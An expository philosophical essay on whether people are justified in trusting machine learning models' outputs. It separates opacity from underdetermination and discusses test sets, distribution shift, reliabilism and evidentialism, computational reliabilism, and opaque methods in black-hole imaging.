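# Opacity and underdetermination as separate obstacles to justified trust in machine learning models

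## What justified trust in a trained model requires

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. Given an X-ray, a loan application or an email, it can return a diagnosis of pneumonia, a probability of default or a spam label. Doctors and banks act on such answers, often before anybody can check them. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about when people are justified in believing a model's answers, and two obstacles recur in their dispute. One is opacity, which means that the people who rely on a model do not know how it gets from input to output. The other is underdetermination, which means that several models fit the evidence equally well but give different answers for new cases.

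### How training and testing work

Most of the philosophical discussion concerns supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, called its label. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The developers first choose a class of candidate functions, called the hypothesis class. For a neural network, the architecture (the number of units and how they connect) determines this class, and each setting of the network's numerical weights picks out one function in it. The developers also choose a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the label. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Another common loss is the square of the difference between prediction and label.

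Training is a search for the function with the lowest average loss on the training examples. For neural networks, the search is usually some form of gradient descent, which starts from initial weights and repeatedly changes them slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The search returns one function, which the developers run on a test set they kept out of training. If the function does well, they put it to use.

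*Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan) traces the need for a separate test set to a double use of data. Developers need data both to choose a function and to estimate its accuracy. If they use the same examples for both, the estimate will be too high, because they chose the function for its fit to those examples. The problem grows with the richness of the hypothesis class. Moving one data point can change the best-fitting fifth-degree polynomial much more than the best-fitting straight line. A deep neural network will overfit even pure noise, matching it closely and then failing on new data. Classical learning theory bounds the error in the accuracy estimate when the class is small relative to the sample, but it offers no informative guarantee for classes as rich as those that deep learning searches. The statistical case for a modern network's accuracy therefore rests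 mostly on the test set.

A test set supports a definite claim about a model's accuracy. Suppose the test cases are random draws from a probability distribution *P*. The accuracy of a function *f* is the probability that *f* gives the right answer on a new draw from *P*. The share of test cases that *f* gets right is an unbiased estimate of that probability, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be, whether or not anyone knows how *f* works. With *n* test cases, the chance that the estimate is off by *ε* or more is at most 2·exp(−2*nε*²). For 1,000 cases and an error of five percentage points, that is about 1.3%.

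The bound does depend on the developers never having used the test set to choose *f*. Grote and colleagues draw the strict conclusion that a test set is good for one use only. Practice can be looser. In Stein and Raidl's description, developers whose model does badly on the test adjust their settings and train again. If they went back to the same 1,000 cases to score fifty different models, the guarantee against any of the fifty scores being five points off would weaken from 1.3% to about 67%, which is hardly a guarantee at all. (The usual remedy is to make such choices on a third set of examples and leave the test set alone until the end.)

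The worry also applies to whole fields of research. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks, shared test sets on which researchers compete, as the dominant way to evaluate models and justify new methods. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports critics' complaint that researchers gradually overfit to benchmarks too.

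### When the cases change

A good score on an untouched test set supports a claim about how well a model will perform on future draws from *P*. It does not show that the cases the model is used on will come from *P*. If their distribution differs from that of the training and test cases, which is called distribution shift, the guarantee no longer applies.

Shifts have many causes. As the virus behind Covid-19 mutated, many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. Grote and colleagues point out that a model can also cause a shift, as when officials use an epidemic forecast to decide when to lift a lockdown and their decision changes the epidemic. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds demographic change, new policies and new ways of measuring. Some models are more vulnerable to shifts than others. A model that classifies medical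 images partly by the annotations in their margins relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Its accuracy may collapse at a hospital that annotates images differently.

How much accuracy models lose outside their original data source varies widely. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports on five models for predicting chronic kidney disease. Their performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. All five models scored a perfect 1.00 on held-out data from their original source, but only 0.48 to 0.58 on a second group of patients.

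The models' stated probabilities did not show that their predictions were unreliable on the new patients. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities until they matched observed frequencies almost exactly on the original data, but on the new patients the average gap between the two was above 0.68 for every model. This was a deliberately extreme stress test on a small demonstration dataset that did not resemble the training data, and the researchers do not offer the figures as an estimate of performance in a clinic.

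*Auto-MD-bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that build medical prediction models, reports a more typical spread of results. It compares each model's score on a new population with its score on the old one. Scores hardly changed on two tasks, one involving new hospitals and one a later period, but for predicting sepsis at a new hospital they fell to between 41% and 63% of their former level. A reader could not have told from the original scores which task would see the drop, and *Auto-MD-bench* concludes that developers have to measure performance under shift separately. The agents rarely looked for weak spots unprompted, and checked results by age or sex in only six of 168 valid experiments.

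So a test score needs to come with an argument that the test cases resemble future cases. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* stresses that this argument is empirical. Specifying a probability distribution does not make future cases follow it. The argument is hardest to make for chatbots, because users can type anything and it is hard to say what population of conversations a test set would represent.

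### Trust, reliance and justification

Trust, in ordinary use, is an attitude that people can hold towards things that don't deserve it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe Zholia Alemi, whose patients trusted her even though she practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. People can also fail to trust a competent speaker because of prejudice. Their confidence in a model is therefore a poor guide to whether they should believe it.

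Reliance requires less than trust. To rely on something is to plan on its happening, which one can do while having doubts. Most philosophers think trust between people is reliance plus something else, perhaps an expectation of goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Annette Baier's test for the difference, in which a friend who lets you down may have betrayed you, whereas a broken alarm clock can only disappoint you. Whether anyone can trust a model in this moral sense is debated, but opacity and underdetermination are obstacles either way.

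Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, takes trusting an algorithm to mean treating its output as sufficient for belief. For example, a doctor concludes that a patient has cancer because the detector reports it. Justified trust here means relying on a model's outputs for reasons good enough to warrant such beliefs, whether or not anyone feels trusting. Justified trust can still be misplaced. If a bad doctor's forged certificates are convincing, a patient who checks them has good evidence for trusting the doctor.

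The two leading general theories of justification disagree about what makes reasons good enough. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, one that yields mostly true beliefs. Such processes include eyesight and memory but not wishful thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) notes that the required share of true beliefs is vague, below 100% but presumably well above half. The believer need not know that the process is reliable or be able to say anything about how it works.

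Vandenburgh observes that if someone believes whatever a model outputs, their probability of forming a true belief is the model's accuracy over the relevant situations. Deciding which situations are relevant raises the generality problem, which Beddor (2026) discusses in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*. When a woman sees a maple tree from her window, the process that forms her belief can be described as vision, vision in good light, or vision on a Tuesday afternoon. Each description fits, and each may have its own success rate. Similarly, a model's accuracy could be measured over all patients, over patients at this hospital, or over patients much like the one being examined. A model can also have high overall accuracy without being able to identify who is ill. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never reports it will be right about 98% of the time, even though its outputs have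 almost no connection to which patients have the disease.

Reliabilism's main rival, evidentialism, holds that a belief is justified if the believer's own evidence supports it. Most evidentialists add that the evidence must be accessible to the believer's mind. Laurence BonJour's story of Norman is meant to support evidentialism. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such a power is possible. He comes to believe, on a hunch, that the president is in New York. His clairvoyance produced the belief reliably, yet many readers judge it irrational.

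Reliabilists have several replies. The one Beddor finds most attractive is that Norman has evidence that he isn't clairvoyant, since a real clairvoyant would by now have noticed some sign of the gift. Evidentialists also imagine a woman whose experiences are just like anyone's but come from a deceiving demon. Her eyesight is wholly unreliable, yet when she has the experience of seeing a tree in front of her, she still seems justified in believing it is there. Reliabilists answer that if justification were a matter of inner evidence, it would be too weakly linked to truth to be worth caring about.

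Simple reliabilism and evidentialism will often give the same verdict on a doctor who has read a model's test results, because the output of an accurate model is itself evidence. They can give different verdicts on a patient who has never heard of the test. If the model is reliable in her case, simple reliabilism makes her belief in the diagnosis justified. An evidentialist will ask what reason she has for that belief, and her only reason may be the hospital's word. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that ordinary people subject to a model's decisions cannot reasonably be expected to evaluate its reliability, and that developers and the authorities who use the model are responsible for showing that it is reliable.

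Both theories must allow that a justified belief can lose its justification when new information comes in. Philosophers call such information a defeater. In *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, Kelp distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. For example, you believe the concert is tonight, then get a message that the band has cancelled. An undercutting defeater removes the support for the belief but leaves open whether it is true. For example, you believe a surface is red because it looks red, then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, which could make it look red even if it weren't.

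Either kind of defeater can apply to a model's output. A biopsy that finds no tumour rebuts a detector's report of cancer. Learning that the developers tested the detector only on a very different group of patients undercuts the report, without suggesting that this patient is healthy. Defeaters are a problem for the simplest form of reliabilism, because your eyesight remains reliable even after someone wrongly tells you that a red lamp is lighting what you see. Goldman added a second condition, that no defeater be present, but reliabilists still disagree about how to define that condition. Epistemologists also disagree about whether information can defeat a belief if the believer is unaware of it. This question matters for a hospital that never asks where its model was tested.

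### The two obstacles

A model is opaque to a person who does not know the steps or features that matter to how it reaches its outputs, so the same model can be opaque to one person and not to another. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) traces the term's use in philosophy to Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. Opacity differs from secrecy, because someone may have every weight of a network and still not know which patterns in the world the network encodes. Stein and Raidl call this prediction opacity. They distinguish it from learning opacity, which is a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training. Even the network's designers may lack that understanding.

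Someone might own a sealed calculator that adds any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. She cannot open it and knows nothing about circuits, but she has checked all 10,000 possible sums. The calculator is still opaque to her, but there is no unchecked sum on which two hypotheses about its answers could differ.

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence supports several incompatible models equally well. For example, a hospital might want to predict which patients will be back within a month of going home. Rule A flags patients who are over 70 and had an earlier admission that year. Rule B flags patients who take five or more medicines and had an earlier admission that year. In the hospital's records, everyone over 70 takes at least five medicines and nobody else does, so the two rules flag exactly the same people and have the same held-out accuracy. But if a 45-year-old man comes in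 who takes six medicines and had an earlier admission that year, Rule B flags him and Rule A doesn't.

Anyone can read both rules in a few seconds and see exactly where they disagree, but not which one to believe. A larger test set with the same pattern would not help them choose. The hospital needs records of patients whose age and medicines don't follow that pattern, or outside knowledge of why people return. Real cases are rarely this simple, and the formal version of the idea, the Rashomon set, also includes models whose error is slightly above the lowest.

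These are toy examples, and it is a matter of dispute how far the clean separation between them survives in a network with billions of weights. The disagreements come down to these questions:

- Does justified trust require access to how a model works, or is a tested record of success enough?
- When equally accurate models disagree about a person or a case, does that undermine trust in each of them, or can it be harmless and even useful?
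- Are opacity and underdetermination two problems, or one problem in two forms?
- Do the methods that produce explanations of models describe those models correctly, and is there a single correct explanation to find?
- If an explanation of a model is correct, what does it justify anyone in believing about the world?
- Can looking inside models decide between two that behave alike on every available test?

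## The view that trust requires access to a model's workings

Some writers on medical AI hold that doctors cannot be justified in accepting a model's output without understanding how the model reached it. Assessing this view requires a definition of what it means to lack access to a model's workings, and most of the literature starts from the one in Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations.

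### Humphreys's definition

In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys called simulations opaque because nobody can directly inspect and verify most of the steps between their initial and final states. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave the definition that others now quote. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process".

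Opacity depends on the time as well as the person. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that someone can study a process until it is no longer opaque to her. Two people can also know different amounts about the same process at the same time, which is one of his reasons for thinking that opacity comes in degrees.

Humphreys also defined a stronger condition. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. "Impossible" here means impossible in practice. Following every addition in a climate simulation is logically possible, but it would take longer than a human lifetime. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes the limits to be time, money and computing power, so better tools can let people know some elements that they previously could not. Humphreys gave little weight to arguments about what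 people could do in principle. A weather simulation that finishes after the weather has arrived is useless for prediction, even if an infinitely fast computer could have finished it in time.

The definition leaves open what makes an element "epistemically relevant". Humphreys says only that it depends on the kind of process, and gives the example of a proof step that one mathematician needs to see and another finds too trivial to write down. For Zednik, an element, such as a step in turning the input into the output, is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another element or the output itself. Different people will therefore need different elements. A bank teller who enters loan applications into a risk model needs to know what the income field means and which output to pass on, while the engineer who maintains the model needs to know about its internal variables.

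Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, thinks the original definition faces a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated climate at each point in time, they are clearly relevant, but scientists can know them all because there are few enough. If the elements are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each of them matters. Durán and Formanek (2018) had proposed a way out by treating the computation as a justification and calling it opaque if a person cannot survey all its steps. The idea comes from a debate about the four-colour theorem, whose proof required a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations that no mathematician could check by hand. Beisbart accepts that simulations are opaque in this way but thinks people mean more by the word. He calls a method opaque to the degree that humans have difficulty knowing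 and understanding why its outcomes arise.

### Where opacity comes from

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, identified three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scores. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret. Most people lack the technical training to read them. Even experts with full access face a mismatch of scale, because machine learning optimises over a huge number of dimensions at once and people do not reason that way. Disclosure would help with secrecy, and education with technical illiteracy, but neither would do much about scale, the source philosophers have discussed most.

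In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks the relevant knowledge. Opacity is "shallow" if a bank tells an applicant only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out why. It is "standard" if the experts don't know either, and "deep" if even the best experts could not possibly know. Müller's main example of deep opacity is whether a dataset is anonymous, which depends on what future methods might extract from the data, perhaps by combining it with other data. A person's nationality usually reveals little, but a rare one might be enough to identify them. He concludes that people often cannot give informed consent to the use of their data, because nobody can tell them what they are consenting to.

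That may be right, but deep opacity is quite different from what Humphreys defined. It concerns what people might one day do with data, and someone who understood every step of every current model would still face it. So it gives more reason to doubt promises about privacy than to doubt a diagnosis.

Experts can also understand one aspect of a system without understanding another. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, of how the code carries it out, and of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data. Climate modellers, for example, join separate models of oceans, ice and clouds, and often add fixes that make the parts work together but have no basis in theory. After enough fixes, a programmer may be able to say what each line does without being able to say what algorithm the whole program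 follows. Machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides training and the one that training produces. Developers usually know the training algorithm well because they chose it, but they did not write the algorithm it produces.

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes *how* a network learns from *what* it has learned, much as Stein and Raidl separate learning opacity from prediction opacity. He argues that researchers can investigate either without the other. In one of his examples, Chang and colleagues (2018) studied networks that pick out particle collisions involving a hypothetical new particle. They removed information about one physical quantity at a time from the data and watched how performance changed. In one version of the problem, the networks could no longer pick out the particle without information about its mass. The physicists had found out what the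 networks were using without needing to know how the weights changed in training.

Boge thinks that ignorance of what has been learned sets deep learning apart from simulation. Programmers who write a simulation begin with a conception of the thing they are simulating and build it into the program, whereas developers of a network begin with data, and training may pick out features of that data that they never thought of.

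### A network with nothing hidden

Whether having every weight removes opacity depends largely on the network. For example, a network with a single layer of hidden units turns a list of input numbers *x* into hidden values *h* = max(*Wx* + *b*, 0) by multiplying the inputs by weights, adding constants and replacing any negative result with zero. Its output, *y* = *w*·*h* + *c*, is a weighted sum of the hidden values plus a constant.

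Suppose a pharmacy uses a very small network of this kind. The input *x*₁ is 1 if a patient takes drug A and 0 otherwise, and *x*₂ does the same for drug B. The two hidden units are *h*₁ = max(*x*₁ + *x*₂, 0) and *h*₂ = max(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, 0), and the output is *y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂. The output is 0 for a patient who takes neither drug, 1 − 0 = 1 for a patient who takes one, and 2 − 2 = 0 for a patient who takes both. So the network flags patients who take exactly one of the two drugs, which would be useful if the drugs only work together. Nine numbers determine everything the network does, and anyone who has them can work out which patients it flags in a minute or two.

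If the same formula is applied to a chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, with 1,000 hidden units, the first layer alone has 50,176,000 weights. A radiologist who had all these weights on paper and did one multiplication a second without stopping would need about 19 months to compute that layer for one patient.

Suppose she finishes the calculation anyway and gets the same score as the computer, 0.93 for pneumonia. She has now checked every step, but she may still not know whether the score is high because of a shadow on the lung or an annotation in the margin. The weights aren't labelled with what they represent, and Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that many units of a network may jointly represent one feature, while each unit may help to represent many features. Zednik similarly argues that if a network has learned to represent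 some abstract property, knowing about that representation explains its behaviour better than knowing the individual weights. A faster calculator would have saved the radiologist 19 months, but she still would not have learned from it what the network was responding to.

### From opacity to unjustified trust

In 2004 Humphreys wrote that where people cannot remove opacity, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" and improve models by trial and error instead. He did not conclude that scientists should distrust their simulations. Creel thinks Humphreys gives up on transparency too early, since partial transparency is often available and helps people find errors. Neither position settles whether opacity takes away a person's justification for believing an output. There are at least three arguments that it does, with quite different premises.

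One argument starts from the need to check a calculation:

1. A person is justified in believing the result of a computation only if somebody can check the steps that led to it.
2. Nobody can check all the steps by which a large neural network reaches an output.
3. So nobody is justified in believing the output of a large neural network.

Premise 2 is true in the practical sense of "can", so the argument depends on premise 1, which looks too strong. Humphreys himself notes a long-standing dispute about whether scientists must know what goes on inside an instrument before they can believe what it displays. If they must, the justification for much of ordinary science is in doubt.

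Checking the steps would also achieve less than the argument suggests. Beisbart points out that verifying a simulation's computations shows that the results follow from the model's assumptions and starting conditions. It doesn't show that the model is right about the world. Similarly, if the radiologist checked all 50 million multiplications, she would confirm only that the network's arithmetic was correct, which hardly anyone who distrusts a diagnostic network doubts.

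A defender could replace premise 1 with something weaker. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, survey the options. In earlier work, Beisbart held that people may believe a simulation's results if they are justified in believing that the program works as intended. For a trained network, this is either too easy or too hard to establish. If the developers intended only that it predict well on the test set, they can easily confirm that it does, but this doesn't show that it works elsewhere. If they intended more, opacity makes that hard to confirm. Symons and Alvarado (2019) require empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory together, a standard few networks could meet. Computational reliabilism, by contrast, holds that a well-supported case for a model's reliability is enough.

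A second argument is about failures that nobody sees coming:

1. If a model relies on a feature that is misleading in the case at hand, that fact undercuts the model's output.
2. People who don't know what a model relies on cannot tell in which cases this happens.
3. Nobody is justified in believing an output if there is a serious chance of an undercutting defeater that they have no way of noticing.
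4. So where there is a serious chance that an opaque model relies on misleading features, the people who use it are not justified in believing its outputs.

This is closer to what worries doctors and engineers. Ratti gives shortcuts and adversarial attacks as kinds of error that are hard to anticipate. In an adversarial attack, someone changes a few pixels, perhaps too slightly for a person to notice, and the network's performance drops. Buijsman and Durán add older cases in which image classifiers failed on familiar objects in unusual places or poses.

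But premise 2 isn't true of every failure. In 2018, Rasp and colleagues trained a network to replace a computationally demanding part of a climate model, and it broke down when the sea surface was more than 4 kelvin warmer than in its training data. Anyone who knew the training temperatures could have predicted this without looking inside the network. Shortcuts are harder to foresee, because someone has to suspect the right feature before they can check whether it is misleading.

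The argument depends most on the word "serious" in premise 3. If the possibility of an unnoticed defeater were enough, no one could ever be justified in believing that a surface is red, since a red lamp might always be shining on it. So a defender of the argument needs evidence that the danger is real for the model in question, and whether it is real will differ from one use to another. Ratti describes networks that sort tumours into molecular types. Biologists can't turn these networks into an account of how cancer works, but they can compare the types with clinical and laboratory measurements, so they have some chance of noticing a bad classification.

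Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider were in a worse position when they considered using deep learning to choose which collisions to keep. According to Creel, the sorting procedure discards all but 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second, and some physicists called the proposed change "a nightmare". The argument seems strong in cases like this, because if a network discarded the wrong collisions, physicists would have little data left from which to discover the mistake.

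The remaining argument is about what decision-makers owe to the people they affect:

1. People who make a decision that seriously affects someone owe that person the reasons for it.
2. Those reasons must include the grounds on which the model judged the case, and not only the fact that the model is accurate.
3. When a model is opaque to the people who use it, they cannot state those grounds.
4. So they cannot give the reasons they owe.

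Müller thinks the whole concern with opacity comes from this practice of giving reasons. An applicant who asks why a bank refused her a credit card wants to know what justifies the refusal and whether it rests on something unfair, not the causal history of the computation. European data protection law contains a right to an explanation, though lawyers dispute how far it goes.

The argument depends on premise 2. A bank might tell a loan applicant that most past applicants with her score failed to repay. Some people would accept that as a reason, and others would object that it describes other people, not her. Müller asks only for justification "to an extent", and demands more where the stakes are higher, as in court. On that view, premise 2 could be true of a prison sentence but false of a restaurant recommendation.

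Even where all three premises hold, the argument bears on the applicant's justification for trusting the model, not the bank's. The bank could have excellent evidence that she will default and still be unable to tell her why. But if she has no evidence about the model's accuracy and nobody can give her the grounds of the decision, she has little reason to believe that it was correct. Secrecy can leave her in this position just as complexity can. A bank that used a five-line rule and refused to disclose it would also owe her reasons, though it could easily supply them.

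### When the model changes

Developers often retrain models to keep up with distribution shift. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that this creates a further kind of opacity, "update opacity", which occurs when experts cannot say why the current version of a model and an earlier version give different outputs for the same input.

In his example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system, accepts its diagnosis and treats the patient accordingly. The developers then update the system. A second patient matches the first in every relevant respect, but the system returns a completely different diagnosis. The same thing can happen without time passing if the doctor works at two hospitals that have each updated their copy of the system on local data.

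She can't simply go with the newer version. Hatherley cites evidence that adding training data sometimes lowers a model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it serves worst. Even changing the order of the training examples can produce a substantially different model. The developers may have shown that the update is better on average, but she still wouldn't know which version is right about this patient.

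Updates also worsen the problem of unforeseen failure. People who work with a model for long enough learn when to rely on it and when to overrule it, even if they don't know how it works. Bansal and colleagues (2019) found that updates disrupt this knowledge, so that people and model together perform worse until the people adjust. A doctor who had learned where the old version went wrong may not realise that her knowledge is out of date.

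Update opacity is less clearly a separate kind of opacity. Hatherley classes it as a subtype of the ordinary inability to say why a model gives the output it does, and a doctor who understood both versions could presumably compare them. The doctor also has to decide which model to trust when two with good records give conflicting outputs for her patient, a difficulty that is separate from opacity.

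### Are human experts any less opaque?

An obvious objection to this view is that people are opaque too. Nobody, including the radiologist, can inspect how a radiologist's brain turns an image into a diagnosis. Müller concedes that human powers of explanation are "not too impressive", and mentions the charge by Zerilli and colleagues (2019) that critics hold machines to a double standard. Hatherley considers the same charge against his own argument. Experts change their minds without telling their colleagues, and many doctors who follow clinical guidelines never learn why committees revise them.

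The objection is strongest against the argument from checking. If justified belief required somebody to check every step, patients could never be justified in believing their doctors. Anyone who thinks patients can be justified has to give up premise 1 or explain why it applies to computers but not to brains.

The comparison is less decisive against the other two arguments, because people and models differ in ways that matter to those arguments. Hatherley's first reply is that human experts can answer questions. A doctor who disagrees with a colleague about a treatment can ask him why, and perhaps learn that he noticed something in the patient's history. Hatherley argues that she can't question a model in this way and may not know how far to revise her own opinion when it disagrees with her. This reply is weaker now that chatbots fluently answer questions about their outputs. The contrast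 has to be about whether the answers are true, and people's accounts of their own reasoning can also be wrong. Still, a colleague's answer often points to something the doctor can check, such as a test result, and that is useful even if it doesn't fully explain how he reached his opinion.

He also replies that people are more stable than models. A small update can dramatically change a model's response to some cases, whereas an expert who gives different advice in different years can often point to a difference in the circumstances. Adversarial examples support the same reply. Buijsman and Durán describe how changing a few pixels can make a network label a panda as a gibbon, a mistake no zookeeper would make. This difference matters for unforeseen failure. Patients don't know how a doctor's brain works, but people have long experience of how other people go wrong, including through tiredness,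 haste and vanity, and much less experience of how networks go wrong.

Hatherley's last reply is that one model may influence millions of decisions, while a doctor influences only a few thousand. This means a model's mistakes can do more harm, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone is less justified in believing a particular output. Scale can also make mistakes harder to detect. Doctors trained in different places tend to make different mistakes, so a second opinion can expose them, but a second hospital running the same version of the same model will get the same wrong answer. Hatherley adds that users are prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion instead of checking for themselves, which makes anyone less likely to ask for a second opinion.

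The comparison with human opacity need not lead people to trust models more. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the official advice on protective equipment for hospital staff changed often and without clear reasons, and Hatherley cites research which found that doctors became confused and distrustful. Their complaint about human opacity was much the same as the one people make about models. One could remove the double standard either by excusing the models or by expecting committees to explain themselves.

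## The view that a tested record of success is enough

Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how the lenses in their telescopes magnified, but Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that Galileo still steadily improved his telescopes. Some philosophers think a tested record of success can likewise justify trust in a machine learning model. The most developed version of this view is computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a computer's output if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the steps.

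### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, propose this view for computer simulations. They agree with Humphreys that nobody can survey every step of a large simulation, but deny that this makes belief in its results unjustified. They start from Goldman's reliabilism, which he illustrated with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made you a good cup today and you still have the machine, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. You have no such reason to expect another good cup from a bad machine that made one by luck. Similarly, the next results of a reliable simulation are more likely to be right than those of an unreliable one that happened to succeed once.

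In one respect they ask for more than Goldman did. They let a scientist believe a result without checking the computation, but she needs reasons to claim that the simulation is reliable. The tests she cites must be reliable too. For example, a simulation of residential segregation that starts by placing households at random is unreliable if its random-number generator isn't random. They admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends. The requirement also moves their view closer to evidentialism, since the scientist now needs evidence and not just a reliable process.

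Durán and Formanek accept several kinds of evidence. Verification shows that a program correctly solves its equations, and validation shows that the results match measurements. Robustness analysis shows that differently built models give the same result. Scientists can also cite the past successes and failures of similar methods and expert judgement, though they consider expert judgement rather weak by itself.

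Durán has since extended the view to machine learning, including medical AI in work with Karin Jongsma in 2021. In *Beyond Transparency* (2026), the latest statement of the view, he treats reliability as a propensity, so it depends on how often a system would be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. He groups the evidence for reliability into technical performance, the scientific knowledge that goes into a system, and other scientists' scrutiny of its results.

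Durán's main success story is BenevolentAI, a system that searches for new uses of existing drugs. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Durán counts in the system's favour that it drew on established links between genes, diseases and drugs. He also counts the debate that followed, in which a critic warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems and the researchers accepted limits on its use. Further laboratory tests supported the drug, but by then the case for it no longer depended much on the system that had suggested it.

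### Accuracy without reliability

Durán insists that accuracy alone isn't enough. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions, and the network reached an AUROC of 0.954. (Durán describes the network as right about 95% of the time, but AUROC doesn't measure that.) When they shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing. So the network had apparently found a real difference between the two groups of photographs.

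Durán denies that the network's success in tests justifies anyone in believing that a particular man is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's categories were not connected to any theory of why people commit crimes. He also thinks that making the network transparent would not have helped Wu and Zhang, because they would have learned only which facial measurements produced the score. He concedes that a defender of transparency could reply that an explanation might have exposed the network's reliance on features that have nothing to do with crime.

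It is less clear that a reliabilist can justify Durán's verdict. If the network would classify 95% of new people correctly, simple reliabilism would count the resulting beliefs as justified even without a theory. Durán's best answer is probably that the lack of a theory is evidence that the network would not be that accurate. On this reading, his other indicators are ways of estimating how a model will perform on untested cases.

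### Imaging a black hole

Astronomers who image black holes can't measure the accuracy of their pictures directly, because they can't see a black hole up close. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to get roughly the resolution of a single dish the size of the Earth. Each pair of telescopes samples only one point of the signal, so the data are sparse and noisy, and many very different images fit them. To get one image, the astronomers have to add assumptions, for instance that the source is compact and that its brightness varies smoothly.

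In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder describe how the astronomers kept such assumptions from deciding the result. For the black hole in the galaxy M87, whose image they released in 2019, they ran three imaging programs and varied the settings of each. A ring kept appearing, but its bright spots moved from one program or setting to another, so the astronomers treated their positions as artefacts. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, they added a fourth program and sorted the images by shape into four clusters, three of which showed a ring.

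The collaboration's published images have not relied on machine learning so far, but it has a growing backlog of data. Its 2024 image of M87's black hole used observations from 2018, and planned telescopes would extend observing from about a week a year to three months or more. Machine learning could speed up the analysis. Doboszewski and Elder think the collaboration could use even completely opaque methods under these conditions:

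- The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- The researchers keep track of biases that their own choices may introduce.
- They first test the method in a domain that people have already explored by other means.
- If they want to go beyond explored domains, the method's results agree with those of independent methods.

Supporters of this view see little reason to require that anyone be able to interpret a method that meets the conditions. The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In one cosmological study, a network estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10%. But networks trained on one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and nobody could easily tell why.

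A search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope archive illustrates how much independent checks contribute. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers trained a network on their classifications. The search then turned up 2,487 possible new trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them, or about 68%. Doboszewski and Elder rightly cite this as a good use of an opaque method, but the network's output alone would have been a fairly weak reason to believe that an asteroid was there. The scientists could do better because people can recognise an asteroid trail by sight.

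Agreement between methods is also weak evidence if the methods have the same errors. The program PRIMO produced a sharper image of M87's black hole from the same observations as the 2019 image. Its developers trained it on about 30,000 simulated snapshots, which they scaled using a mass estimate that came partly from the earlier analysis, so any agreement with the 2019 image may be partly built in. Doboszewski and Elder also advise against believing any detail finer than the telescopes can resolve, since no independent method can check it.

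The opacity that worries them most comes from simulations, not machine learning. To interpret an image physically, astronomers compare it with simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity. In 2022 the collaboration tested simulations of Sagittarius A* against eleven observational constraints, including its size and how much its light varies. None of the standard simulations met all eleven. Six with less standard assumptions did at first, but each failed at least one when the astronomers ran it for longer.

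A model can fail a test without being opaque. Doboszewski and Elder call these simulations opaque because nobody can tell why they fail. The physics may be incomplete, a measurement may be wrong, or the numerical methods may be at fault. Even the scientists who built the simulations don't know what to change. Any errors in the simulations would carry over to a network trained on them. But a clear class of simulations fits the observations of M87's black hole, so the same training data might be good enough for that black hole and not for the other.

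### Hints and findings

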